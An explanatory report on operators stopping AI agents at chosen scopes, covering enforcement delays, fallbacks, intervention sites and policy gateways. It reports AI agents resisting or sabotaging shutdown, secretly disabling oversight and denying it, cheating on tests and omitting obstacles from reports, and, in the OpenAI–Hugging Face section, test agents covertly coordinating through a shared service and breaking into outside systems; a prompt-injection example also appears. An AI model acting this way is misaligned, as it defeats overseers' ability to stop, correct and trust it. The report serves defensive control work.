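# Scoped restrictions on AI systems: stopping one capability, connector, customer, region or the whole system

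## What does it mean to restrict an AI system at a chosen scope?

A scoped restriction on an AI system is a rule that blocks or limits part of what the system does and leaves the rest running. When a system causes harm, the company that operates it can switch off one function, such as sending email, cut one link to outside software, suspend one customer, close the service in one region, or shut down the whole system. Governments have also begun to order such measures.

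Wherever the operator draws the boundary, some harm may continue because part of its cause lies outside (residual harm), and legitimate use inside may stop along with the harmful use (collateral disruption). A more precise boundary reduces this disruption, but maintaining that boundary takes more software, which can fail.

### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system is built around a model, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. A language model cannot send an email by itself, but it can produce a request to send one. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step, in a loop. This software is the agent program, which many engineers call a harness or a scaffold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus the harness that runs the loop with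 it. Its glossary distinguishes an instance, which is one running agent with its own context, from the specification behind it. A single specification may therefore be running as thousands of separate agents when somebody decides to stop it.

The agent program reaches outside services, such as a mailbox or a customer database, through connectors. A connector consists of the link to a service and the credentials that the service accepts. Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that connectors change what a company has to protect. Corporate security developed to guard boundaries that data might cross, but an agent reads, plans and alters business records from inside those boundaries, and a series of steps can do damage even when the rules permit each one.

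Most commercial systems serve many organisations from shared machines. Each organisation is called a tenant, and its data and settings should stay separate from other tenants'. Providers also divide their services into regions. "Region" can mean where the user is, where the computers are, or whose law applies, and all three may differ for a single request.

Operators change the settings of all these parts through a control plane. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide *Control planes and data planes* describes it as the machinery for changing a system and propagating each change to wherever it takes effect. The data plane does the everyday work. AWS explains that the terms come from network routers, where the data plane moves packets according to rules that the control plane creates and distributes. A restriction on an AI system is likewise sent through the control plane to an enforcement point,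 the place in the software that checks each request and allows or refuses it.

### Scope, effect, issuer, duration

Scope is one of four things that define a restriction. It is the set of requests and actions to which the restriction applies. The software identifies those requests by a scope key, an attribute such as a tool name, a customer ID or a country. If the system does not record the key, nobody can enforce the scope. Anthropic faced this problem on June 12, 2026, when the U.S. government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

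A restriction's effect is what happens to a request inside its scope. The obvious effect is refusal. Tallam proposes six others: the software can pause an action, escalate it to a human, narrow the agent's authority, modify the details of the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back a change already made. An operator may also specify a fallback for the system to use instead. For example, an assistant that can no longer send email might save its messages as drafts for a person to check.

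The issuer is whoever imposes the restriction: the operator, a tenant's own administrator, the owner of the connected service, or a government. The duration can be a fixed time, or the restriction can last until a condition is met or somebody lifts it, which may take a very long time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) treats time limits as part of ordinary access too. It argues that static permissions are not enough because agents choose their tools as they go, and that access should come with an explicit scope, bounds on its parameters, an expiry and a way to revoke it.

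### Scopes as sets of requests

Suppose a provider sells an office assistant with 6 connectors and 12 capabilities to 400 tenants. The provider runs it in 4 regions, where "region" means the location of the servers that handle a request.

| Connector | Capabilities that use it |
|---|---|
| Mail | read email, send email |
| Customer database | look up records, change records, send email |
| Calendar | read calendar, book meetings |
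| File store | read files, share files |
| Team chat | read messages, post messages |
| Payments | issue invoices, pay refunds |

Sending email appears twice because this customer database, like many real ones, has its own mailing function. The table therefore has 13 capability-connector pairs.

Every request to the assistant then has an address with five entries:

(capability, connector, tenant, region, model version)

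The provider runs one model version, v1, so there are 13 × 400 × 4 = 20,800 possible addresses, or tuples. A scope is a set of these tuples. The simplest way to write a scope is to fix some entries and leave the others at "any". "Email sending" is (send email, any, any, any, any). "Email sending, for tenant T only" is (send email, any, T, any, any), the intersection of the email scope and the scope of everything T does. This intersection contains 8 tuples, two mailing routes in each of four regions.

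Tuples count kinds of request, not traffic. A tenant that accounts for 1 in 400 of the tuples might send half the mail.

In the incident, an employee of tenant T, an insurance broker, asks the assistant to mail every client a renewal statement. The agent looks up the records in the customer database, pairs them with the wrong addresses, and begins sending clients' personal details to strangers through the mail connector. Servers in the northern region are handling the job. A client complains after 200 messages have gone out, with 1,100 left to send. Nobody knows the cause yet. The agent program might have a bug, the model might be behaving differently after an update, T's database might contain a damaged table, or an outsider might have planted instructions in a document that the agent read. The 200 messages cannot be recalled because, as Perez notes, no interruption at any point in the system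 undoes a message already sent.

Each of the five levels would block a different set of tuples.

| Level | Scope | Tuples blocked | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | (send email, any, any, any, any) | 3,200 | Any tenant's records can leave as shared files or chat messages |
| Connector | (any, mail, any, any, any) | 3,200 | The customer database can still send email |
| Tenant | (any, any, T, any, any) | 52 | The other 399 tenants keep every function |
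| Region | (any, any, any, north, any) | 5,200 | T and everyone else can carry on in three regions |
| Global | (any, any, any, any, any) | 20,800 | Nothing within the assistant |

The restrictions in the table can't be ranked simply from gentle to severe, because they block different things. The capability and connector restrictions block the same number of tuples but have only half of them in common. Switching off email sending also disables the database's mailing function, whereas cutting the mail connector leaves that function available but stops people from reading their mail. Suspending T blocks only 52 tuples, but it takes away T's calendar, files and payments, which the email restriction does not affect.

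An AI system can be restricted by what it does (a capability or connector), whom it serves (a customer) or where it operates (a region). A global stop includes all four of these scopes, but none of the four includes another, so they can't be ranked from narrowest to widest.

If a responder switches off email for everyone and then replaces that rule with a suspension of T, email comes back on for the other 399 tenants, even though the new response may seem tougher. To be sure of blocking more than before, the responder has to add the new restriction to the old one.

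The notation is also limited to describing one request at a time. Tallam gives the example of an agent that has read confidential material and should therefore lose the right to send anything outside for the rest of the session, although the same message would be harmless in another session. That rule would suit the broker's incident well, but expressing it takes a sixth entry, a record of what the agent has already done, which the system has to keep. Some capabilities also have no tool name to use as a key. Finding flaws in software is a skill of the model itself, so the provider has to judge what a request is about before it can tell whether a restriction applies.

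### Permission beforehand, restriction afterwards

Limiting a program to part of what it could do is an old idea in computing. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of them underlie most of what follows. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. The current term for the extent of that damage is "blast radius", the share of users, data or systems that a fault can affect. Fail-safe defaults mean that access is denied except under conditions the designer specifies. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which people outside cannot use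 to enter and people inside may use only in an emergency.

Both principles concern permission that somebody sets in advance. A restriction during an incident is something else: it removes requests from a set that the system already permits. If P is the set of permitted tuples and S is the scope of the restriction, the requests that still go through are P − S. The smaller P is to begin with, the less S has to catch. Tallam's design keeps P small when authority passes from a person to one agent and on to another, by allowing the last agent only what every member of the chain holds. It remains a proposal; Tallam has measured the decision engine but leaves a test of the full system against a live agent benchmark for later. (Tallam uses "capability" in an older sense that Saltzer and Schroeder also define, a ticket that proves a right of access. Here the word means something the system can do.)

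The two kinds of rule also fail differently. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to refuse access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that denies access tends to let requests through, possibly without anyone noticing. An emergency restriction is usually a rule that denies access. If the provider's engineer types "send_mail" when the tool's name is "send_email", the rule matches nothing, the assistant reports no error, and the broker's remaining 1,100 messages go out. The same typo in a list of permitted tools would stop the mail and bring complaints within minutes.

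Revoking permission raises a problem of timing that granting it in advance does not. Saltzer and Schroeder considered a file owner who revokes a user's access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. They concluded that provisions for changing access matter at least as much as the initial rules. The same problem arises, with more at stake, when an agent is restricted halfway through 1,300 emails.

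### A published ladder, and its readiness

There are already published lists of what an operator should be able to stop. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveys twenty ways to govern AI models while they are in use and includes an entry called the "inference-time off-switch" (inference is the running of a trained model). It has four rungs:

1. limit the rate of access after detecting misuse or a worrying capability;
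2. suspend a specific customer or workspace;
3. retire a specific model version on a published timeline, with notice to customers;
4. terminate the platform itself under specified catastrophic conditions.

Compared with the tuples, these rungs mix effects and scopes. Rate limiting is an effect and could apply at any scope; in the broker's case it would mean fewer misdirected emails per minute. Suspending a customer is a restriction at the tenant level. Retiring v1 applies to every tuple with v1 as its fifth entry, and because the invented provider runs only v1, it would block all 20,800 tuples unless another version took over. A retirement with notice would also help little on the morning of an incident. The list has no rung for a capability, a connector or a region. Ansari covers content filtering, tool permissions and limits by jurisdiction in separate entries, which fits the view that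 these are different dimensions rather than lower rungs.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 23, also mixes dimensions of scope. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop inference, terminate user access, suspend an "account, user, or use pattern", and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, including disabling or restricting a single capability. Restricting a "use pattern" is the hardest of these to enforce, because the pattern may have no recorded key until somebody identifies it.

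Ansari rates the off-switch "currently deployable", the most mature of four grades. The grade means that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, and Ansari states that it does not mean the mechanism is complete or robust. The evidence comes from four vendors, each offering only part of the list. For example, Anthropic documents an escalation from throttling to suspension to termination, and the evidence for OpenAI is that it gives advance notice before retiring a model. To check the grades, a second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and gave five of them the same grade as Ansari.

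The rating also depends on who is trying to get around the switch. It holds for ordinary users and for a cooperative deployer, meaning a company that runs the model and follows its own procedures. Ansari lowers the rating to partial against a medium-capability adversary who fine-tunes the model, retraining it to evade controls, and to inadequate against a high-capability one. These lower ratings seem too harsh for the rungs listed here, because they assume controls that work inside or through the model. An account suspension works outside the model, and Ansari acknowledges that outside controls can survive retraining. They survive only while the altered model runs on the provider's machines. The provider cannot suspend or shut down a copy that a state hosts itself, and Ansari rates the off-switch inadequate in that case.

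## How does a restriction take effect, and what keeps running after it?

Suppose the provider in the broker's incident switches off email sending for everyone. A responder enters the rule in the control plane, which copies it to cache servers so that thousands of programs don't have to query the control plane at once. The agent program fetches a copy at intervals. After the next fetch, the enforcement point checks each request against the new rule and refuses the model's next attempt to send an email.

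The model receives the refusal as text, like any other tool result. It may report the problem to the broker's employee or try another way to finish the job, such as posting the statements in the team chat. Some emails have already passed the enforcement point and are waiting in a queue. Nothing checks them again before they are sent, so they still reach the wrong people.

### Why the check belongs outside the model

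The provider could instead add a line to the model's instructions telling it not to send email. Experiments on shutdown suggest that this would be unreliable. Perez reviews work by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when their instructions explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, the standing text that ranks above user messages, made most models more likely to resist.

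The 97% figure comes from an artificial dilemma, and models often identify such experiments as possible tests. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios that Perez also cites, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest of the misbehaviours measured. Drift was more common, in which an agent takes a series of sensible-looking steps that ends in misbehaviour. But even a 16% rate of resistance is far too high for a control that people rely on in an emergency.

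An outside check can work because the model's output has no effect until the program acts on it. As Perez points out, an operator can revoke the program's credentials, close its account or cut its connection whatever the model writes. This holds only while the agent can't change the program or the rules the program reads. An agent with permission to edit its own configuration could delete the email restriction.

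### Checking who sent the command

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, in which a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. It had inferred who its owner was mainly from the display name and the tone of the conversation. The design mistake is the same as when an agent resists shutdown, because in both cases the model decides whether a command is binding.

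A stop command needs two checks. Authentication establishes who sent it, for example through a digital signature that only the sender's key can produce. An impostor has more identities to try when more people can stop the system. Authorisation establishes whether the sender may impose a restriction of that scope. The broker's administrator should be able to suspend tenant T but not to stop email for the other 399 tenants. Perez argues that both checks, and the machinery that carries out the stop, should work independently of the agent.

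Strict checks can also lock out the right person. For example, the login service may fail in the same incident that a responder is trying to contain. Limiting what the command can do is one way to make a looser check tolerable. Much of the damage in the display-name case came from deleting files and transferring privileges, and a stop command doesn't need to do either.

### How many actions get through

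The delay between the decision and its effect has several parts, which add up. Take some invented numbers for the provider's assistant. The agent program asks for new rules every 30 seconds, the copy it receives may be up to 60 seconds out of date, and actions that have already passed the check take 10 seconds to clear the queue. In the worst case the delay is:

30 + 60 + 10 = 100 seconds

An agent that takes 5 actions a second will take 500 more during the 100-second delay. If the change falls at a random moment in the polling and cache cycles, those two waits average 15 and 30 seconds, so the delay averages 55 seconds and the agent takes 275 more actions on average.

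Suppose each of the broker agent's actions is one email. The remaining 1,100 emails then take 220 seconds to send. If the responder acts at once and the restriction takes effect 100 seconds later, it stops the last 600. If she first spends two minutes working out what is happening, all 1,100 will have been sent by the time it takes effect.

Cutting off the supply of credentials can take far longer to have an effect. Many services accept a token, a temporary credential that the agent program obtains from an issuer and presents with each request. Suppose the responder disables only the issuer, and the mail service accepts existing tokens for 60 minutes without checking with the issuer. At five actions per second, an agent that has just obtained a token can take up to 18,000 further actions. The broker's emails would all be gone within four minutes, while the provider's dashboard correctly showed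 the issuer as disabled.

The invented delays are plausible. A tianpan.co blog post, *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, follows a command through a typical service for switching software features on and off. Copying the setting between regions takes one to three seconds, a cache may hold the old value for 30 to 60 seconds, and the application usually polls once a minute. A web page that does its own polling adds another 30 to 60 seconds. The total is about two to three minutes. The post gives typical values without measurements, and its opening story of a switch that took 43 minutes has no source. But its explanation, that each delay is a reasonable default chosen for a purpose other than stopping an agent, is convincing.

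tianpan.co recommends a faster switch for agents that can do irreversible damage. The program keeps the rule in its own memory, and the control plane pushes changes to it without waiting for a poll, which brings the delay down to between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. The same switch can trip automatically when a count passes a threshold. A limit of 100 outgoing emails a minute would have halted the broker's agent after 20 seconds, before the client complained. It would also have halted every correct mailing of the same size, so the provider would need a way to approve those in advance.

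An operator can find the real delay only by running a drill and measuring the time from the keypress to the last request served. tianpan.co suggests repeating the drill every quarter, because another team may lengthen a cache or polling interval without realising that the emergency switch depends on it.

Somebody has to notice the problem before a restriction can begin. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that runs agents on its own code. One of the gaps it lists is a 30-minute delay in monitoring. At five actions a second, that delay allows 9,000 actions before anyone sees a warning, eighteen times as many as the 100-second switch allows. The half hour was not measured at any particular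 company, but it suggests that shortening the monitoring delay may help more than a faster switch.

### Permission that ends by itself

The delays so far arise because the agent is allowed to continue until a stop reaches it. The alternative is permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. If the agent's permission to send email lasts 60 seconds at a time, the responder can withhold the next renewal, and no message has to reach the agent. The agent then stops within 60 seconds, plus 10 for the queue, and takes at most 350 more actions. An hour-long token also lapses, but an hour is much too long for the broker.

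Perez describes proposals to build renewal into the processors that run AI models, so that a chip would stop working without a fresh licence key from its manufacturer or a regulator. Normally, a system keeps running until someone stops it. How much renewal helps depends on who decides whether to renew and what evidence they have. If software renewed the broker agent's permission every minute without checking what the agent was doing, the agent could still send every email.

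Short-lived permissions also make every agent depend on the renewal service. If that service goes down, every agent soon stops, including those doing nothing wrong.

### When the control plane is unreachable

An enforcement point will eventually lose contact with the control plane, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it does then. It can fail open, letting requests through, or fail closed, refusing them. A common compromise is to keep using the last copy of the rules, which preserves any restriction that had already arrived. New restrictions can't reach the enforcement point during the outage, so for a responder facing a new incident this amounts to failing open. If permissions expire unless renewed, the system fails closed once they lapse.

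In a common chemical plant design that Perez describes, a loss of power or signal drives the process toward a safe state. Engineers work out that state in advance and shut the plant down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can itself release the material they want to contain. Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task poses a milder version of this problem. The agent may have cancelled a meeting to rebook it, or updated half of a set of linked records. Refusing the next request prevents new errors but leaves the job half done, and somebody has to close the remaining scheduled tasks and instructions one by one.

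The provider can choose separately for each capability. If agents lose contact with the control plane, it might let them keep reading calendars under the old rules for an hour but block emails and refunds after two minutes. An afternoon's outage would then stop email for all 400 tenants, even though no agent had misbehaved. Failing open would avoid this, but anyone who could knock out the control plane could also keep new restrictions from arriving.

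Attackers have already targeted shutdown systems. Perez cites Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers built it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Six places to stop an agent

The enforcement point in the agent program is one of several places where someone can intervene. Perez identifies six, from the model down to the power supply, and says the list is not exhaustive and gives no sequence for a shutdown.

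| Site | What a halt achieves | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no further output | The program may carry out instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The agent loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program stops running | Someone or something can start the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
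| The model's servers | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The compute hardware | Users lose access to the processors | Processors that people already own, since export controls govern purchase and not operation | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment stops | Effects elsewhere, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

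Capability and connector restrictions usually act at the second site, where software can distinguish one tool or tenant from another. A power cut stops the broker's agent even if it tries to keep running, but it also stops every other customer's work on the same machines. Controls further down the table are harder to evade on the machines they reach, but they disrupt more unrelated work because they can't separate one customer's work from another's.

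Control is also split between companies. The provider of the office assistant may rent its model from another firm. The assistant's provider can shut down its own program but not the model's servers, so other customers can still use the model. The model's provider can stop answering requests but can't recall an instruction that the program has already passed to the mail service.

None of the six halts undoes completed work, which for Perez includes sent messages, orders, payments, calendar and database entries, and changed records. He proposes a delay between the instruction and the irreversible effect, but only for actions whose potential harm justifies the wait. A bank could hold a transfer before settlement, a file store could keep deleted files recoverable, and a mail system could hold messages before release. Holding messages helps only if somebody looks at them before they are released.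 In the broker's case, a hold would not have stopped the first 200 messages, because the first person to notice was a client who had received one.

### Isolated agents that found each other

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI crossed several of these boundaries during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a computing environment with no direct internet access, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave each other notes, which grew into a message board.

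Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13 to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began as an offshoot of the cheating. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agent that created the board handed its work to a successor as its own computing budget ran down. Stopping the first agent at that point would have achieved little, because the successor already had its work.

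Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI could redact their report, but they write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

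OpenAI's responders had intervened before the attack. The technical report by OpenAI gives the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Investigated an alert and traced it to the test, where agents were using the package service as a message board; on-call staff advised against any need to stop the run | The test and the message board |
| July 5–7 | Took the package service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with known routes closed, and resumed cyber tests | On July 8 agents reached the internet by another route and started a new board |
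| July 19–20 | Stopped active runs, blocked the test, and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Other work with the same family of models |
| By July 23 | Reported all work with that model family shut down, and locked the model files | One little-used version of the model |
| July 29 | Found and shut down that version | No further version that OpenAI reports |

The early July restriction was narrow. It closed the routes that responders knew about but left the agents, their task and the shared service in place. Within about a day of the restart, the agents had found a substitute, a weakness Perez attributes to halts at the tool interface. He also treats the channel between the agents as a seventh site, missing from his original six. If the responders had understood what the board was for, they could have designed the restriction to cut it. OpenAI acknowledges that the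 leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp the board's significance.

The June decision not to stop the run is also consistent with Carlucci and colleagues' finding that AI companies' public documents name someone authorized to expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody authorized to reduce it. Companies may have given someone this power without publishing it. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or terminate activity in such an incident.

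Hugging Face discovered the break-in without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaw that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They then used AI agents to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which took hours instead of the usual days. Their first attempt had failed because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the attack data, so the team switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

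The disclosure appeared on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in the meantime agents gained further access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. On July 20 the responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21 and credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems.

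Hugging Face could expel the agents but could not stop them running. OpenAI could, but it did not know that the agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Material left in place after a halt can also help later agents. According to OpenAI, agents in a later run found material from the earlier activity in the package service and used it to regain administrator access.

How far the incident applies to commercial products is debatable. OpenAI says that in a test it built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual agent program and instructions, and that its automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI made these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security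 controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Agents from developers other than OpenAI also cheat on tests. Perez cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every leading model it tested attempted to cheat and none reliably acknowledged it. He also cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight mechanisms and denied it when confronted. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's report that it has stopped.

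## What can be contained by switching off one capability?

How much a capability restriction contains depends on whether the capability is a tool or a skill. A tool is software outside the model, such as the function that sends an email, and the enforcement point can refuse every call to it. A skill, such as finding flaws in software, is something the model learned in training, so an operator has no separate program to disconnect. The provider can only suppress the skill by training the model to refuse, running classifiers (smaller models that sort text by subject or risk) over requests and answers, or routing suspicious requests to a weaker model. All of these methods depend on detecting requests for the skill, and detection is sometimes wrong.

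Companies sometimes withdraw single features within days. In July 2026, as part of launching its Muse Image model, Meta gave its chatbot a feature that made pictures based on public Instagram accounts. Users asked whether they had knowingly agreed to this use of their photos. Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, reports that Meta removed the feature in less than a week, called the removal a pause, and did not say whether the feature would return. Google Earth dropped an AI feature after one day, according to Stan (2026) in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*.

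Meta could easily choose what to switch off because the complaints named the feature. Withdrawing it stopped Meta's chatbot from making new pictures of this kind, but did not affect pictures that people had already made. Anyone can still save a public photo and upload it to another image generator.

### A switch and its fallback

In *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, AWS treats taking a whole agent offline over one faulty feature as disproportionate. It puts the switch at the gateway, the software between the agent and its tools. An operator can change a policy there (a machine-readable rule about which agent may use which tool) without rebuilding and reinstalling the agent. For switches in the agent's own code, AWS suggests having the agent check a settings service often enough to respond within seconds.

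AWS lists three common mistakes. Some teams have to redeploy the agent to disable anything, which prolongs the incident. Others build a switch with no fallback, so the agent breaks instead of continuing with reduced functionality. Some don't tell users that a feature is off.

Suppose the office assistant's fallback is to save emails as drafts. When a responder switches off sending, the agent program sends the model a status message that each email is waiting for a person, and it shows the broker's employee a notice. The renewal statements pile up as drafts. The employee opens a few, sees the wrong names at the top, and reports the error. Her report helps the engineers look for the cause.

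This works only if somebody has tested it beforehand. AWS advises checking that a fallback produces acceptable results, not just that it raises no error. Checking only for errors would miss a draft that has lost its attachment, or a mailbox with a "send all" button that would let a hurried employee release every wrong statement at once.

Suppose the provider also has a switch for refunds but never built a fallback. A responder switches refunds off while an agent is halfway through cancelling a customer's policy. The agent has already marked the record "refunded". It tries to pay, gets an error with no explanation, retries several times, and tells the employee that the refund is on its way. The switch has prevented a possibly wrong payment, but the company's records are now wrong and the customer is waiting for money that nobody has sent.

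The agent program should notify the user, because the model's reply may omit the problem. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, more often leave the obstacles they met out of descriptions of their work. OpenAI says it is investigating why.

AWS also recommends counting how often agents use each fallback and raising an alarm when the count exceeds its normal level. If drafts jump from 20 an hour to 400 while sending is switched on, the mail connector is probably failing. The count can also reveal a restriction that isn't working. After a responder switches off email, the number of drafts should rise. If it stays flat while agents are busy, the rule may contain a typo and match nothing.

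### Every route to the same effect

Switching off "send email" blocks only calls with that name, even if the switch works perfectly. The broker's problem is that clients' personal details are reaching strangers, and the assistant can still cause that in other ways.

| Capability still on | How details could reach a stranger |
|---|---|
| Book meetings | The calendar sends guests an invitation, with free text in the description |
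| Share files | The file store sends the recipient a link |
| Post messages | Some chat channels include guests from other companies |
| Issue invoices | The invoice goes to a client, with free text in its lines |

Containment therefore requires switching off every route to the harmful effect. For the assistant, those routes are the two ways of sending email plus these four capabilities. The restriction grows from 3,200 tuples to 9,600, which is 46% of everything the assistant can do, and tenants lose internal meetings and team chat along with the risky messages.

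The provider can recover much of this by inspecting each call. It could allow invitations, shared files and chat messages when every recipient belongs to the tenant's own organisation, so internal work would continue. Invoices normally go to outsiders, so they would have to stop or wait for a person. This approach needs another scope key, because the software must know which organisation each recipient belongs to, including guests in a chat channel.

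Inspection of this kind becomes unreliable when the agent has a general-purpose tool, such as a shell that lets it run any command on a computer. A short script can contact a mail server or fill in a web form, but it reaches the gateway only as a call to "run code". Searching the script for mail commands would catch the obvious versions, but there are many other ways to code the same action. It is safer to block outgoing network connections from that computer, except to an approved list. Even an approved connection can be used for another purpose, as when OpenAI's agents turned the package service into a message board.

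A browser raises the same difficulty, because an agent that can click on a screen can open a webmail page and send a message without calling any mail tool. The provider would have to restrict the sites the browser can reach or switch the browser off.

An agent that is blocked from one action may look for another route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused an agent's action. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the refusal in 7.3% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. In nearly all of these it retried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, never tried to get around the refusal.

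These results are encouraging about deliberate evasion, but they don't cover the more ordinary case of an agent that switches to another route without meaning to evade the restriction. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an agent passes the test if it ends the task or looks for a safer alternative. The broker's agent might regard the team chat as a safer alternative. A well-behaved agent with an unfinished job is likely to try such a substitute, so the provider can't rely on good behaviour to close the other routes.

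### What permission policies achieve in tests

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built and tested a system that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. The rules cover both the tool and the details of the call, so one might permit posting to the chat service, but only to Alice. The system blocks any call that matches no rule.

Their example shows how the list changes during a task. A user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email about the week's tasks requires. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a chat service, so the policy expands to include reading mail and posting on Slack. It then narrows to posts addressed to Alice. One of the recent emails contains an instruction, planted by an attacker, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.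 The agent follows the instruction and calls the email tool, but the system refuses the call because no rule permits it. The agent then posts the summary.

A language model writes the policy and proposes the changes, so an attacker might trick it too. Shi and colleagues therefore pass each proposal to a solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly. The solver checks whether the current policy already permits every call that the proposed one permits. If it does, the change only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise, it adds permissions and needs approval.

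Shi and colleagues ran the system on two standard sets of agent tasks that contain attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the system and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same, with at most a marginal loss for some models. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools before the agent started, let more attacks through and reduced task completion because it could only block a tool completely or leave it completely open. This is evidence that narrower restrictions can reduce both harm and disruption to useful work, at least when software writes the rules for each task.

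The main results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. That makes them more impressive in one way, but the solver's guarantee against added permissions had no effect in those runs. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of changes needed a decision, which is manageable in a benchmark but could still mean a long queue across 400 tenants.

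*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that the protection depends on correct and complete policies, and that planted instructions may lead the update mechanism to relax them. It also notes that rules about tool calls don't stop harmful text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and others that matter for substitution: their rules don't yet cover agents that click on screens, and the version that users can install without changing the agent's code misses tools built into the agent itself.

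The system might not have helped the broker. If an outsider had planted the wrong addresses, a good policy could have refused them. But if the agent paired names with the wrong addresses, each email was still a call to the right tool for the employee's task. To catch that mistake, a rule would have to compare the contents of each statement with its recipient.

### Suppressing a skill

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a provider restricting a capability that isn't a named tool. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity ability "Critical", the top level of its own risk scale. With suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses most requests for advanced cybersecurity work of this kind.

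OpenAI uses several safeguards to suppress the skill. It trained Astra to refuse. While the model generates an answer, classifiers monitor its internal activity for suspicious patterns. If they find one, the system holds back the text until a separate check blocks or allows it. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for cybersecurity and biology content, and passes anything relevant to a slower model that checks the answer against a list of prohibited help. Users who keep trying may face stricter refusals or have their accounts suspended or banned.

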